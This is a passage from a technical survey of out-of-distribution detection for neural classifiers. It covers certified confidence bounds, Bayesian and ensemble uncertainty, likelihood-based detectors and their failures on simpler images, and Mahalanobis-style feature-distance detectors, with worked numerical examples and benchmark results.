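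Suppose the inputs are single numbers, the two densities are bell curves centered at 0 with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and $\lambda = 1$. Even if the underlying classifier labels every input "dog" with 100% probability, the combined confidence is 0.83 at 0, 0.53 at 3 and 0.50 at 5. But at 1 it is 0.79, whether the input is familiar or unfamiliar.

Meinke and Hein prove two guarantees. The first is that, beyond a distance that can be calculated from the fitted densities, no class gets a probability above $(1+\epsilon)/K$, where the developer chooses $\epsilon$. The second is an upper bound on the confidence anywhere within a given distance of a given input. To test the second guarantee, they computed the largest region around each of 200 random noise images in which CCU's confidence could not exceed $1.1/K$. They then searched these regions for the images that other detectors scored highest.

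The confidence of a plain CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 96.8% on ordinary noise but 0.0% on the noise found by the search. The AUROCs of ODIN, of an average of five networks, and of a network trained to be unconfident on sample outliers also dropped from above 96% to 0.0%. CCU's AUROC stayed at 100%.

Random noise is far OOD. On CIFAR-100 images, which are near OOD, CCU had an AUROC of 94.2%, compared with 87.3% for the plain network and 95.3% for the network trained on sample outliers without any guarantee. CCU's advantage over the plain network on these images therefore seems to come from training on outliers rather than from its certificates. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) acknowledge in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* that CCU gives no guarantee for inputs close to the ID data, because Gaussian mixtures are too simple to describe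 complex images.

Later methods guarantee low confidence throughout small neighborhoods of realistic out-of-distribution images. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) trained networks to classify digits and guaranteed low confidence on images of letters, although the networks had never seen letters. The method replaces each color value with an interval and computes, layer by layer, an interval that must contain the output. The bounds become loose in deep networks, so the classifier has to be shallow, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 91%.

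Meinke and colleagues avoid this loss by certifying a separate, small network that estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an input is ID. The final probability for class $k$ is $q(x)\,p_k(x) + (1-q(x))/K$. However confident the main classifier is, the result cannot exceed

$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,q_{\max},$$

where $q_{\max}$ is an upper bound on $q$ over all images that differ from $x$ by at most 0.01 in any color value, on a scale from 0 to 1. With ten classes and $q_{\max} = 0.05$, the confidence is at most 14.5%. The combined system also approaches a confidence of $1/K$ infinitely far from the data, under a condition that held in every case checked, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.99%, practically the same as a plain network's 95.01%.

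The certificate guarantees that a tiny change cannot turn a low-confidence image into a high-confidence one, but the original image may already have high confidence. If the small network misclassifies a fox as an ID animal and $q_{\max}$ is 0.95, the upper bound on confidence is 95.5%, which is too high to be useful.

Meinke and colleagues calculated a guaranteed AUROC, the lowest that an attacker could cause by altering every OOD image within the permitted range. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and photographs of house numbers as OOD data, the guaranteed AUROC was 53.3%, compared with 98.3% without an attack. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, it was 17.3%, compared with 76.6%. No current method, including theirs, could give a useful guarantee for the FPR@95 under attack. The training also needs suitable sample outliers, so such a system is not a counterexample to the impossibility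 theorems for detectors that learn from ID data alone.

### Label uncertainty and novelty

Li and colleagues argue that all scores based on logits measure the wrong thing. These scores measure label uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which known class an input belongs to, while detection requires knowing whether the input comes from a different distribution. A picture of a cat and a dog is ID but has high label uncertainty. A fox is OOD, but if the classifier recognizes dogs by their pointed muzzles, label uncertainty is low. Li and colleagues extend the criticism to detectors based on features and generative models, and argue that neither larger models nor training on outliers removes the problem.

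Their evidence for the first kind of failure comes from ImageNet, where many images contain objects from several classes but have only one official label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out the images to which several labels apply. These images had, on average, much higher uncertainty than other ID images. Logit-based scores distinguished them from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

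Ambiguous ID images also make it harder to reject OOD images that the classifier is confident about. Suppose a tenth of ID pictures show both a cat and a dog and get the lowest confidences, between 0.5 and 0.6. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID pictures must lie within that range, so the detector accepts every picture of a fox with a confidence above 0.6.

To illustrate the second kind of failure, Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks in CIFAR-10, then tested it on images of dogs. The network labeled many dogs as trucks, and its confidence scores for them overlapped completely with those for real trucks, so no threshold could separate the two. Much larger networks had similar trouble with photographs of striped textures, which the logit-based scores detected about as poorly as guessing would.

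They also tested 14 image models, with ImageNet as ID data and three OOD datasets. The average FPR@95 was 66.5% for the maximum softmax probability and above 60% for the maximum logit, entropy and energy scores. A detector using an uninformative score would accept 95% of OOD images at this threshold. These scores therefore clearly help distinguish OOD images from ID images, but detectors using them still miss most OOD images.

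The language results are worse but harder to interpret. Li and colleagues used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right on 96.3% of ID test pairs. On SNLI, a dataset built from image captions, the FPR@95 was between 95.0% and 95.7%, no better than guessing. However, SNLI uses the same three labels, so this is a covariate shift, and the model may still answer correctly. QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, is a different task and so a fairer test of semantic shift. The paper's text reports an FPR@95 above 92% on QNLI, but its results table gives 82.6% to 88.4%. Even at the lower figures, the detector accepts more than four in five QNLI pairs.

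The thesis is right that no formula can separate foxes from dogs that have the same logits. Label uncertainty can still be a useful substitute for novelty, because the two are often correlated. The strength of the correlation depends on the classes and on the unfamiliar inputs, and a developer with only ID data cannot measure it.

### Where low confidence is still useful

A developer may care more about errors than about novelty. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the maximum softmax probability to detect both misclassified ID inputs and OOD inputs. If the probabilities are correct, the classifier errs on about 27% of the ID inputs to which it assigns a confidence of 0.73. Rejecting a picture that could be either a cat or a dog avoids a likely mistake, although the rejection counts as a false alarm on a novelty benchmark. Like Chow's rule, this method does not reject a fox that the classifier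 confidently labels "dog".

These scores also need no retraining, no sample outliers and no access to the training data, and the maximum softmax probability requires almost no extra computation. Even Li and colleagues describe it as highly competitive, including on the more sophisticated benchmarks. For example, in Meinke and Hein's comparison with CIFAR-10 as ID data, the plain network's confidence had a higher AUROC than a detector based on distances between features on all four sets of photographs, by 2.7 to 4.5 points. However, the distance-based detector was a simplified version and had performed better in earlier work.

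### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

A single network's output does not show whether another network trained on the same data would answer differently. With an ensemble, the developer trains several networks separately and averages their probabilities. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior, which describes how plausible different weights are given the training data. The developer draws many sets of weights from the posterior and averages the resulting predictions.

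This makes it possible to split uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data themselves, as when a picture is too blurred for anyone to tell what it shows. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which network is right, and more training data can reduce it. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $p_\theta$ for the class probabilities they produce and $H$ for entropy, then

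$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p_\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The last term is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which measures how much the networks disagree.

Suppose two networks both give an ambiguous picture the probabilities (0.5, 0.5). The total uncertainty is 0.693, all of it aleatoric. For a fox, one network gives (0.99, 0.01) and the other gives (0.01, 0.99). The average and the total uncertainty are the same as before, but 0.637 of the total is epistemic. Mutual information, which measures this epistemic part, can therefore be used to distinguish an ambiguous ID picture from a fox on which the networks disagree. A single network's confidence cannot. But if both networks label the fox "dog" with 99% probability, the mutual information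 is zero.

Li and colleagues argue that this kind of agreement becomes typical as the amount of ID data grows. The posterior narrows around a single set of weights, the sampled networks become nearly identical, and epistemic uncertainty vanishes even for foxes. Suppose the fox's "dog" logit exceeds its "cat" logit by 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 4 across sampled networks. By a standard approximation, the averaged confidence is about 0.81. With 100 times as much data, the standard deviation would typically fall to 0.4 and the confidence would rise to 0.98, practically the same as for a single network. When Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian final layer on fixed features, the posterior narrowed and detection became worse as they added training data.

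The argument assumes that ID data eventually determine all the weights. If some feature is always zero for cats and dogs, the training data carry no information about its weight in the final layer, and the posterior for that weight can stay as wide as the prior. Networks can then continue to disagree about a fox that activates the feature, so epistemic uncertainty about that fox can remain. It still vanishes for a fox whose features all vary among cats and dogs.

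Raina and Schmah trained ordinary and Bayesian networks on small sets of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 handwritten digits and tested them on clothing and three sets of unfamiliar characters. The table shows AUROCs averaged over these four OOD datasets. Predictive entropy is the total uncertainty from the formula above.

| Training images | Entropy, ordinary network | Predictive entropy, Bayesian network | Mutual information, Bayesian network |
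|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 46.8% | 85.8% | 86.7% |
| 1,000 | 73.3% | 91.8% | 90.4% |
| 5,000 | 79.4% | 95.6% | 95.3% |

The Bayesian network's advantage shrank as the training set grew, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' argument, but its detection improved. This does not contradict their claim about unlimited data, because 5,000 images is a small number and the networks were also learning better features. Still, it shows that more ID data does not necessarily make Bayesian detection worse in practice.

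The results on CIFAR-10 are less favorable to mutual information. These experiments used 5,000 training images and networks already trained on ImageNet. Predictive entropy improved on the ordinary network's entropy by only 0.3 to 1.1 points. Mutual information, which isolates the epistemic part of the uncertainty, made detection worse, with an AUROC of 56.4% on textures compared with 95.9% for the ordinary network's entropy. The best score in this setting was the maximum of the logits averaged over the sampled networks, which had an AUROC of 97.6% on textures. Averaging thus improved detection slightly, but it used 500 sampled networks, which gives up much of the computational advantage of confidence scores.

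Meinke and Hein found little benefit from an ensemble of five networks trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images. The ensemble's AUROC was slightly higher than a single network's on CIFAR-100 images (88.2% versus 87.3%) but lower on house numbers (90.3% versus 95.8%).

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) replaces probabilities for single classes with degrees of belief in sets of classes, and reports better OOD detection than with traditional approaches. Such a network can assign belief to the set {cat, dog} without dividing it between the two animals, which represents ignorance more directly than giving each a probability of 50%. But the sets still contain only the known classes, so none of them includes an unfamiliar animal such as a fox.

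## Detectors based on the probability density of inputs

A classifier's confidence depends only on what separates the known classes, which is why it can confidently label a fox as a dog. Density-based detectors ignore the classes and estimate how ID inputs are distributed. The developer fits a generative model to ID examples to get a probability density $p(x)$ over all possible inputs, then uses $s(x) = \log p(x)$ as the score. The density at an input is called its likelihood, and the detector flags inputs with low likelihood. Christopher Bishop proposed this check for neural networks in 1994. The idea seems sound because a density must integrate to 1, so raising it on cats and dogs should lower it elsewhere.

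### House numbers score higher than the training photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible network $f$ that turns an image into a vector of the same length, and training makes these vectors resemble draws from a standard Gaussian with density $p_Z$. The density of the image follows exactly from

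$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The last term, the volume term, measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$.

They trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing. The OOD images were house numbers from the SVHN dataset and handwritten digits from MNIST. The table gives the average number of bits per dimension, $-\log_2 p(x)/d$, where $d$ is the number of color or gray values in a picture. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

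| Training data | Held-out ID images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (digits) |

Both models gave the unfamiliar images higher likelihoods. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value means that the density at a typical house-number image is about $10^{994}$ times the density at a typical CIFAR-10 image. The whole distribution of likelihoods had shifted, so a few outliers cannot explain the difference in averages.

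Nalisnick and colleagues found the same failure in two kinds of generative model besides Glow: a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones, and a variational autoencoder, which describes images through a smaller set of hidden variables. Averaging five Glow models changed almost nothing, and the house numbers received higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 pictures throughout training. However, a model trained on house numbers correctly gives CIFAR-10 pictures a lower likelihood, so the failure occurs in only one direction.

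### High density does not mean high probability

The CIFAR-10 model gives house numbers a high density but never generates anything like one. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) use a standard Gaussian to explain how this can happen. In 3,072 dimensions, the Gaussian's density is highest at the origin, about $10^{667}$ times the density at a typical sample. Yet samples lie about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$ from the origin, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The probability of a region is its density times its volume, and there is vastly more volume near radius 55 than near the origin. Samples therefore concentrate in a thin shell, an example of a typical set, and practically never fall near the point of highest density.

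If the OOD inputs come from a Gaussian with the same center and half the standard deviation, they lie at a radius of about 27.7, where the ID density is far higher than at radius 55.4, where the ID inputs lie. A detector that scores inputs by their exact ID density would have an AUROC of practically 0%, although a detector that checked the radius would separate the two groups almost perfectly.

House numbers resemble this case in one respect. They have roughly the same average color values as CIFAR-10 pictures but vary less around them. If both distributions have mean $x_0$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ and $\Sigma_{\mathrm{ID}}$, a second-order approximation gives

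$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{OOD}}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ID}}[\log p] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_{\mathrm{OOD}} - \Sigma_{\mathrm{ID}})\big].$$

Near a peak the curvature $\nabla^2 \log p$ is negative, so data with less variance have a higher average likelihood. For a version of Glow with a constant volume term, Nalisnick and colleagues show that the approximation predicts a higher likelihood for house numbers whatever the network's weights. It also predicts that moving all color values toward middle gray raises the likelihood, which they confirmed on both datasets. By the same logic, the detector would assign a higher likelihood to a faded photograph of a fox than to a sharp one.

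This account does not fully apply to ordinary Glow, where house numbers get a higher density than CIFAR-10 pictures because of the volume term. Their vectors $f(x)$ have a slightly lower Gaussian density than those for CIFAR-10 pictures, so they are not near the center of the Gaussian.

### Simple images and local pixel patterns

Another explanation is that the models assign higher likelihood to simple images. Neighboring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, and a model that has learned this predicts smooth images well, whatever they show. Images of a single color had the highest likelihood under the CIFAR-10 model, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

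In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues directly tested how an image's complexity affects its likelihood. They averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single color. The likelihood under a model trained on CIFAR-10 rose at every step. They then measured an image's complexity by its file size after lossless compression. Across 12 datasets, the correlation between file size and likelihood was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. File size alone would therefore have worked about as well as likelihood for detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

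In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) attribute this failure to the architecture of flows. They found that flows learn local pixel correlations and transformations that are not specific to the training images. Detection improved when they redesigned the coupling layers, the building blocks of a flow, to favor the content of the images. Coupling layers cannot be the whole cause, since PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders fail in the same way without them. All of these models may fail because a model can reach a high likelihood through local patterns without representing what a picture shows.

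### Whether the model's density is simply wrong

If no photograph in the CIFAR-10 distribution could be a house number, the true ID density at house numbers is zero, and a model that puts a high density there is wrong. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) therefore blame poor model fit. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, agree that the high-density regions contain little probability, but dispute this explanation. They used a model's own samples as the ID data, so that the model's density was exactly right by definition. A flow trained on FashionMNIST still gave its own samples lower likelihoods than it gave MNIST digits.

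So a model can fail this way even if it fits its ID data well. A good fit does not show that the density around house numbers is right, and ordinary training does little to correct it. If a model moves a share $\delta$ of its probability onto house numbers, the average log-likelihood of the training data falls by only $-\ln(1-\delta)$. For $\delta = 10^{-6}$, that is about a millionth of a nat, and a million samples from the model would contain about one house number.

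Such a small share of the probability can still produce a high density if it occupies a small enough volume. Kamkari and colleagues give a three-dimensional example in which ID data form a thin sheet and OOD data form a thread. Suppose the model assigns 99.9% of its probability to the sheet and 0.1% to the thread. Both are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 along the directions in which they extend and 0.0001 across them. The density at the center of the thread is then ten times that at the center of the sheet, because the thread is thin in two directions and the sheet in only one.

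The number of directions in which the data can vary around a point is called the local intrinsic dimension, here 2 for the sheet and 1 for the thread. Simple images vary in fewer ways than complex ones, so a model can give them a high density while assigning them very little total probability. Complex images occupy more volume, so giving them a high density would take enough total probability that the model would generate them. This explains why the failure occurs with simple images and not complex ones, but not why the density rises around house numbers in particular. Kamkari and colleagues attribute that to the bias toward local pixel patterns.

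### Density depends on how the data are recorded

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) trace the problem to a property that even a perfect density has. If an invertible function $g$ re-encodes a one-dimensional input as $y = g(x)$, the density becomes

$$p_Y(g(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|g'(x)|}.$$

Suppose the brightness of ID pictures is uniform between 0 and 1, so the density is 1 everywhere. If the camera stores the square of the brightness instead, the density is 5 for a picture with brightness 0.1 and 0.56 for one with brightness 0.9. The pictures contain the same information, but the dark one now has a familiarity score nine times as high. In one dimension, a suitable encoding can make any continuous density uniform, and the score then can't help identify OOD inputs within the ID range.

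Unlike the ID density alone, the ratio $p_{\mathrm{ID}}(x)/p_{\mathrm{OOD}}(x)$ does not have this defect, because the factor $|g'(x)|$ appears in both densities and cancels.

Kamkari and colleagues reply that the argument assumes overlapping supports. If ID and OOD inputs never coincide, the true ID density can be zero at every OOD input, and re-encoding the inputs doesn't change that. This is a valid limit on the argument about perfect densities, but the problem remains for fitted ones. A flow with a Gaussian base has a positive density everywhere, so its ranking of cats and foxes still depends on how the camera stores their pictures.

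### An exact density can be a worse score than a wrong one

Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the encoding is fixed and the supports overlap. The ID inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and the OOD inputs one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true ID density is highest at 0 and falls equally on both sides, so it ranks inputs by $-|x|$. An ID input $X$ outranks an OOD input $X'$ when $|X| < |X'|$, which is equivalent to

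$$(X' - X)(X' + X) > 0.$$

The two factors are independent, and each is Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 2. Each is positive with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.921$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The product is positive if both factors are positive or both are negative, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 0.921^2 + 0.079^2 \approx 85.5\%.$$

A Gaussian with mean −10 is a badly wrong model of the ID data. Its density decreases from left to right over the range where the inputs fall, so it ranks inputs by $-x$. An ID input $X$ outranks an OOD input $X'$ when $X < X'$, which has a probability of 92.1%. No score can do better, because the ratio of the two true densities, $e^{2-2x}$, also decreases from left to right.

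The example shows that fitting the ID data better does not necessarily improve detection, but it does not show that bad models are better in general. The wrong model does well only because its error happens to be in the direction away from the OOD inputs. If the OOD inputs had a mean of −2 instead, its AUROC would fall to 7.9%, while the true density would still reach 85.5%.

Li and colleagues found the same tension in practice. They trained flows of different sizes on CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces, and used CIFAR-10 as OOD data. The flows that assigned the lowest likelihood to faces were poor at detecting OOD images, but beyond a certain point a higher likelihood made detection worse.

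The difficulty arises partly because a density describes the ID data in more detail than the developer needs. In another example from Li and colleagues, the ID pictures show 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a given breed of dog is 100 times rarer than a given breed of cat. A model that captures these frequencies will assign a much lower density to a typical dog than to a typical cat, but this difference doesn't help detect an OOD input such as a fox. Li and colleagues conclude that a density should cover only the attributes that distinguish ID from OOD inputs, but choosing those attributes requires knowing what counts as OOD.

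### Dividing by a second density

The best score is a ratio of two densities, so one fix is to substitute another density for the unknown OOD density. Ren and colleagues (2019) trained a second model on randomly perturbed copies of the ID data and divided the first model's likelihood by the second's. The perturbed copies should keep the background of the pictures but not their content, so the effect of the background should cancel. This amounts to assuming that OOD inputs are distributed like perturbed ID inputs.

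Serrà and colleagues use a file compressor as the second model. If $L(x)$ is the compressed size of the image in bits, the score is

$$s(x) = \log_2 p(x) + L(x) = \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{2^{-L(x)}}.$$

The compressor serves as a general model of images that gives each picture a probability of $2^{-L(x)}$. Suppose a photograph of a cat takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the generative model and 4.5 under the compressor, while a house number takes 2.4 and 2.6. The house number has the higher likelihood but the lower score (a difference of 0.2, compared with 1.0 for the cat), because it is easy for any model to predict.

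With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC from 8.3% to 95.0% on house numbers and from 60.9% to 93.1% on traffic signs. It helped less with near OOD images. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose from 58.2% to 73.6% with Glow, and only from 52.6% to 53.5% with PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN. Even the 73.6% overstates how well the method detects OOD images, because the ID images in this test were the model's own training images. The AUROC for separating these from new CIFAR-10 pictures, which are also ID, was 61.8%, so the score partly reflects whether the model has trained on a picture. The correction assumes that OOD inputs look like images in general, and CIFAR-100 pictures compress much like those in CIFAR-10.

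### Testing for typicality

The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues flags a likelihood that is too high as well as one that is too low. For a batch of $M$ inputs it computes

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \left|\,-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p(x_m) - \hat{H}\,\right|,$$

where $\hat{H}$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the training data. It flags the batch if $\hat{\epsilon}$ exceeds a threshold set by repeatedly drawing batches from held-out ID data.

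With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the typicality test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, compared with 1% of in-distribution batches. A standard $t$-test on the average likelihoods flagged 44% and 100% of the house-number batches. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from flagging unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones, rather than from the test's definition of typicality.

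The test assumes that OOD inputs have a different average likelihood from ID inputs. It flagged only about 20% of OOD batches from CIFAR-100, even with 150 images in each. When Glow was trained on celebrities' faces, the likelihoods of faces and of CIFAR-10 pictures peaked at nearly the same value, so no threshold could have reliably rejected the CIFAR-10 pictures without also rejecting the faces. A mixed batch can also go undetected, because high-likelihood house numbers can offset low-likelihood noisy pictures.

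Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on which property one checks. An input whose 3,072 values all equal 1 lies at the typical distance of 55.4 from the origin of a standard Gaussian, so it passes a test based on radius. But it fails a test based on the average of its values, which is 1, whereas the average for Gaussian samples is 0 with a standard deviation of 0.018. The origin fails the radius test but passes the average test. The usual definition of the typical set uses density as the property to check, so the result again depends on how the data are recorded.

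### Local dimension and diffusion models

Kamkari and colleagues turn their explanation into a detector with two thresholds. The detector accepts an image only if the image's likelihood and estimated local intrinsic dimension are both high. For a flow, the estimate counts the directions in which a small change to the vector $f(x)$ noticeably changes the image. The method assumes that OOD inputs either have a low likelihood or vary in fewer ways than ID inputs.

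They also tested diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and now produce some of the most realistic pictures. A detector can score an image by the ordinary likelihood the model gives it, or by the reconstruction error, which is measured by adding noise to the image, letting the model remove it and comparing the result with the original. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity strongly affects the likelihood of diffusion models too, and proposed a third score, a ratio that corrects for this. The table gives AUROCs from the comparison by Kamkari and colleagues, who had to adapt that ratio to a different type of diffusion model.

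| Score | CIFAR-10 vs. house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs. faces | House numbers vs. CIFAR-10 | House numbers vs. faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, likelihood | 6.3% | 39.1% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Flow, ratio to a background model | 29.9% | 39.6% | 30.2% | 9.9% |
| Flow, complexity correction | 83.5% | 47.9% | 77.1% | 63.9% |
| Flow, likelihood and local dimension | 93.6% | 65.5% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Diffusion, likelihood | 6.4% | 36.0% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
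| Diffusion, likelihood ratio | 82.9% | 55.3% | 32.6% | 35.7% |
| Diffusion, reconstruction error | 87.6% | 63.0% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| Diffusion, likelihood and local dimension | 94.4% | 64.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The first dataset in each heading is the ID data. In the last two columns the ID data are simple, and plain likelihood works almost perfectly. The ratios and the complexity correction make detection worse there, in some cases far worse than guessing. Researchers often leave out such easy pairs, which had hidden this weakness. A developer who doesn't know whether unfamiliar inputs will be simpler or more complex than the familiar ones can't tell whether the ratios or the complexity correction will help.

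The two-threshold detector avoids that loss, but its AUROCs are somewhat optimistic. They are calculated using, for each false-alarm rate, the pair of thresholds that turns out to catch the most OOD images, whereas a deployed detector needs one pair chosen before any OOD inputs arrive. Because the thresholds can be set to ignore the dimension whenever likelihood alone works better, the AUROC can never fall below that of likelihood alone. Even with thresholds chosen this way, the AUROC for faces with CIFAR-10 as ID data stayed near 65%.

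Detection by reconstruction error depends on a model being unable to restore unfamiliar images, and the version in the table also needs a separate pretrained network to compare pictures. However, Li and colleagues found that the Diffusion Transformer, a large modern model trained on ImageNet, often accurately restored noisy photographs of textures, even though it had never trained on them. A score based on the model's training loss failed badly on textures but did reasonably well on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals.

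### Modeling features instead of pixels

If low-level patterns cause the problem, one remedy is to fit the density to a pretrained network's features instead of pixels. *Spatial Autoregressive Modeling of DINOv3 Embeddings for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Erdil, Schulthess and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical scans. DINOv3, a pretrained image network, converts each small patch of a scan into a vector of 384 features. A second network, trained only on healthy scans, predicts each patch's features from those of the patches before it, and a patch with a low likelihood counts as abnormal.

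The task was to mark the abnormal pixels within a scan, rather than accept or reject the whole image. The measure of success was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the detector finds more of the abnormal pixels with fewer false alarms. On brain scans, the best version of the method scored 73.9%, compared with 11.0% for a similar model fitted directly to pixels. On retinal scans, the scores were 61.4% and 15.1%.

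The gain depends on features that preserve the difference between diseased and healthy tissue. On liver scans, where most methods did badly, the density of features scored only 8.6%, compared with 4.1% for pixels and 25.3% for the best rival method. A density model that fits the features better also does not always detect better. When Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to the features of an ImageNet classifier, detection of images from new classes improved steadily as they made the fit worse.

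## Detectors based on distance between internal features

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced the best-known detector based on distance. The detector fits a Gaussian to each class in a classifier's feature space and scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. This distance measures how far the input's features lie from the class average, relative to the spread of the training data.

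### The Mahalanobis detector step by step

Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of input $x$, usually from the layer before the logits. The detector needs one pass over the $N$ training examples, of which $N_c$ belong to class $c$.

1. Average the features of each class: $\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\phi(x_i)$.
2. Subtract the class average from each training example's features, which leaves a deviation $r_i$, and pool the deviations from all classes into one covariance matrix: $\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i r_i^\top$.
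3. Score a new input by its squared distance to the nearest class average, with a minus sign so that higher means more likely ID:

$$s(x) = -\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c)^\top\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c).$$

Suppose there are only two features. Four training cats have the features (2, 0.5), (2, −0.5), (−2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5), and four dogs form the same pattern around (6, 0). The class averages are (0, 0) and (6, 0). Within each class, the variance is 4 for the first feature and 0.25 for the second.

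| New picture | Squared distance to cats | Squared distance to dogs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at (2, 0) | 4/4 = 1 | 16/4 = 4 | −1 |
| B, at (0, 2) | 4/0.25 = 16 | 36/4 + 4/0.25 = 25 | −16 |

Both pictures are 2 units from the average cat, but cats often differ that much in the first feature and rarely in the second. If each class follows a Gaussian, 95% of its members have a squared Mahalanobis distance below 5.99, so a threshold of −5.99 on the negative of that distance accepts A and flags B.

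One reason to assume Gaussian features is that, if every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the class probabilities given the features have exactly the softmax form that the last layer computes. A softmax classifier need not have Gaussian features, though. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* supports the assumption by noting that assigning inputs to the nearest Gaussian classified them about as well as the softmax did. But detection depends on the distance to the nearest class, which classification accuracy does not measure.

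The 2018 version also moved each input slightly toward the nearest class, much as ODIN does, and combined distances from several layers. It weighted the layers using a logistic regression trained on both ID and OOD examples, as *Igeood* (2022) describes. Later work mostly uses a single layer and no OOD examples.

### What later versions change

Relative Mahalanobis fits one more Gaussian to all training features regardless of class, and subtracts the distance to it. Its proponents wanted a ratio of two densities, which they considered better suited to near OOD inputs. In the example, the overall Gaussian is centered at (3, 0), with variances of 13 and 0.25. The second feature varies equally within classes and overall, so its contribution cancels. Picture B now scores 0.69, the same as an exactly average cat, while A scores −0.92. Canceling the second feature removes noise if that feature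 is irrelevant, but here it is the only sign that B is unusual.

Nearest-neighbor detectors replace the Gaussians with the distance from an input's features to those of its $k$-th closest training example. With $k=1$ and a fixed threshold, this is Garov and Chaudhuri's rule for a guaranteed gap, applied to features. ViM combines features and logits. It finds the directions in which ID features vary most, measures how much of a new feature vector lies outside them, and appends this amount to the logits as the logit of an extra class.

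*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) divides each feature vector by its length before doing the original Mahalanobis calculation. For example, (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8), so only direction matters. The paper compares the detectors on 44 networks, using ImageNet as the in-distribution data and five out-of-distribution datasets.

| Detector | Average FPR@95 |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7% |
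| Nearest neighbors | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| ViM | 41.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalized | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% |

The length of a feature vector matters because nearly all samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian have about the same length. In SwinV2, a network with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, lengths varied far more than that, both within and between classes. The detector gave shorter vectors higher scores, whether the picture was ID or OOD. Pictures of a single color often activate a network only weakly, which produces short vectors, so the detector accepted some of the easiest OOD inputs. On three networks, the plain detector accepted at least a tenth of the images in 5, 10 and 14 of 17 simple synthetic test sets. With normalization, it did not accept that many in any of the sets.

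Normalization lowered the FPR@95 on 41 of the 44 networks. The largest drop, from 95.5% (no better than guessing) to 44.5%, was on a ResNet-50 trained to place images of the same class close together. Two of the three exceptions were trained with a recipe that already produced feature lengths close to those expected under a Gaussian.

### Missing differences and irrelevant directions

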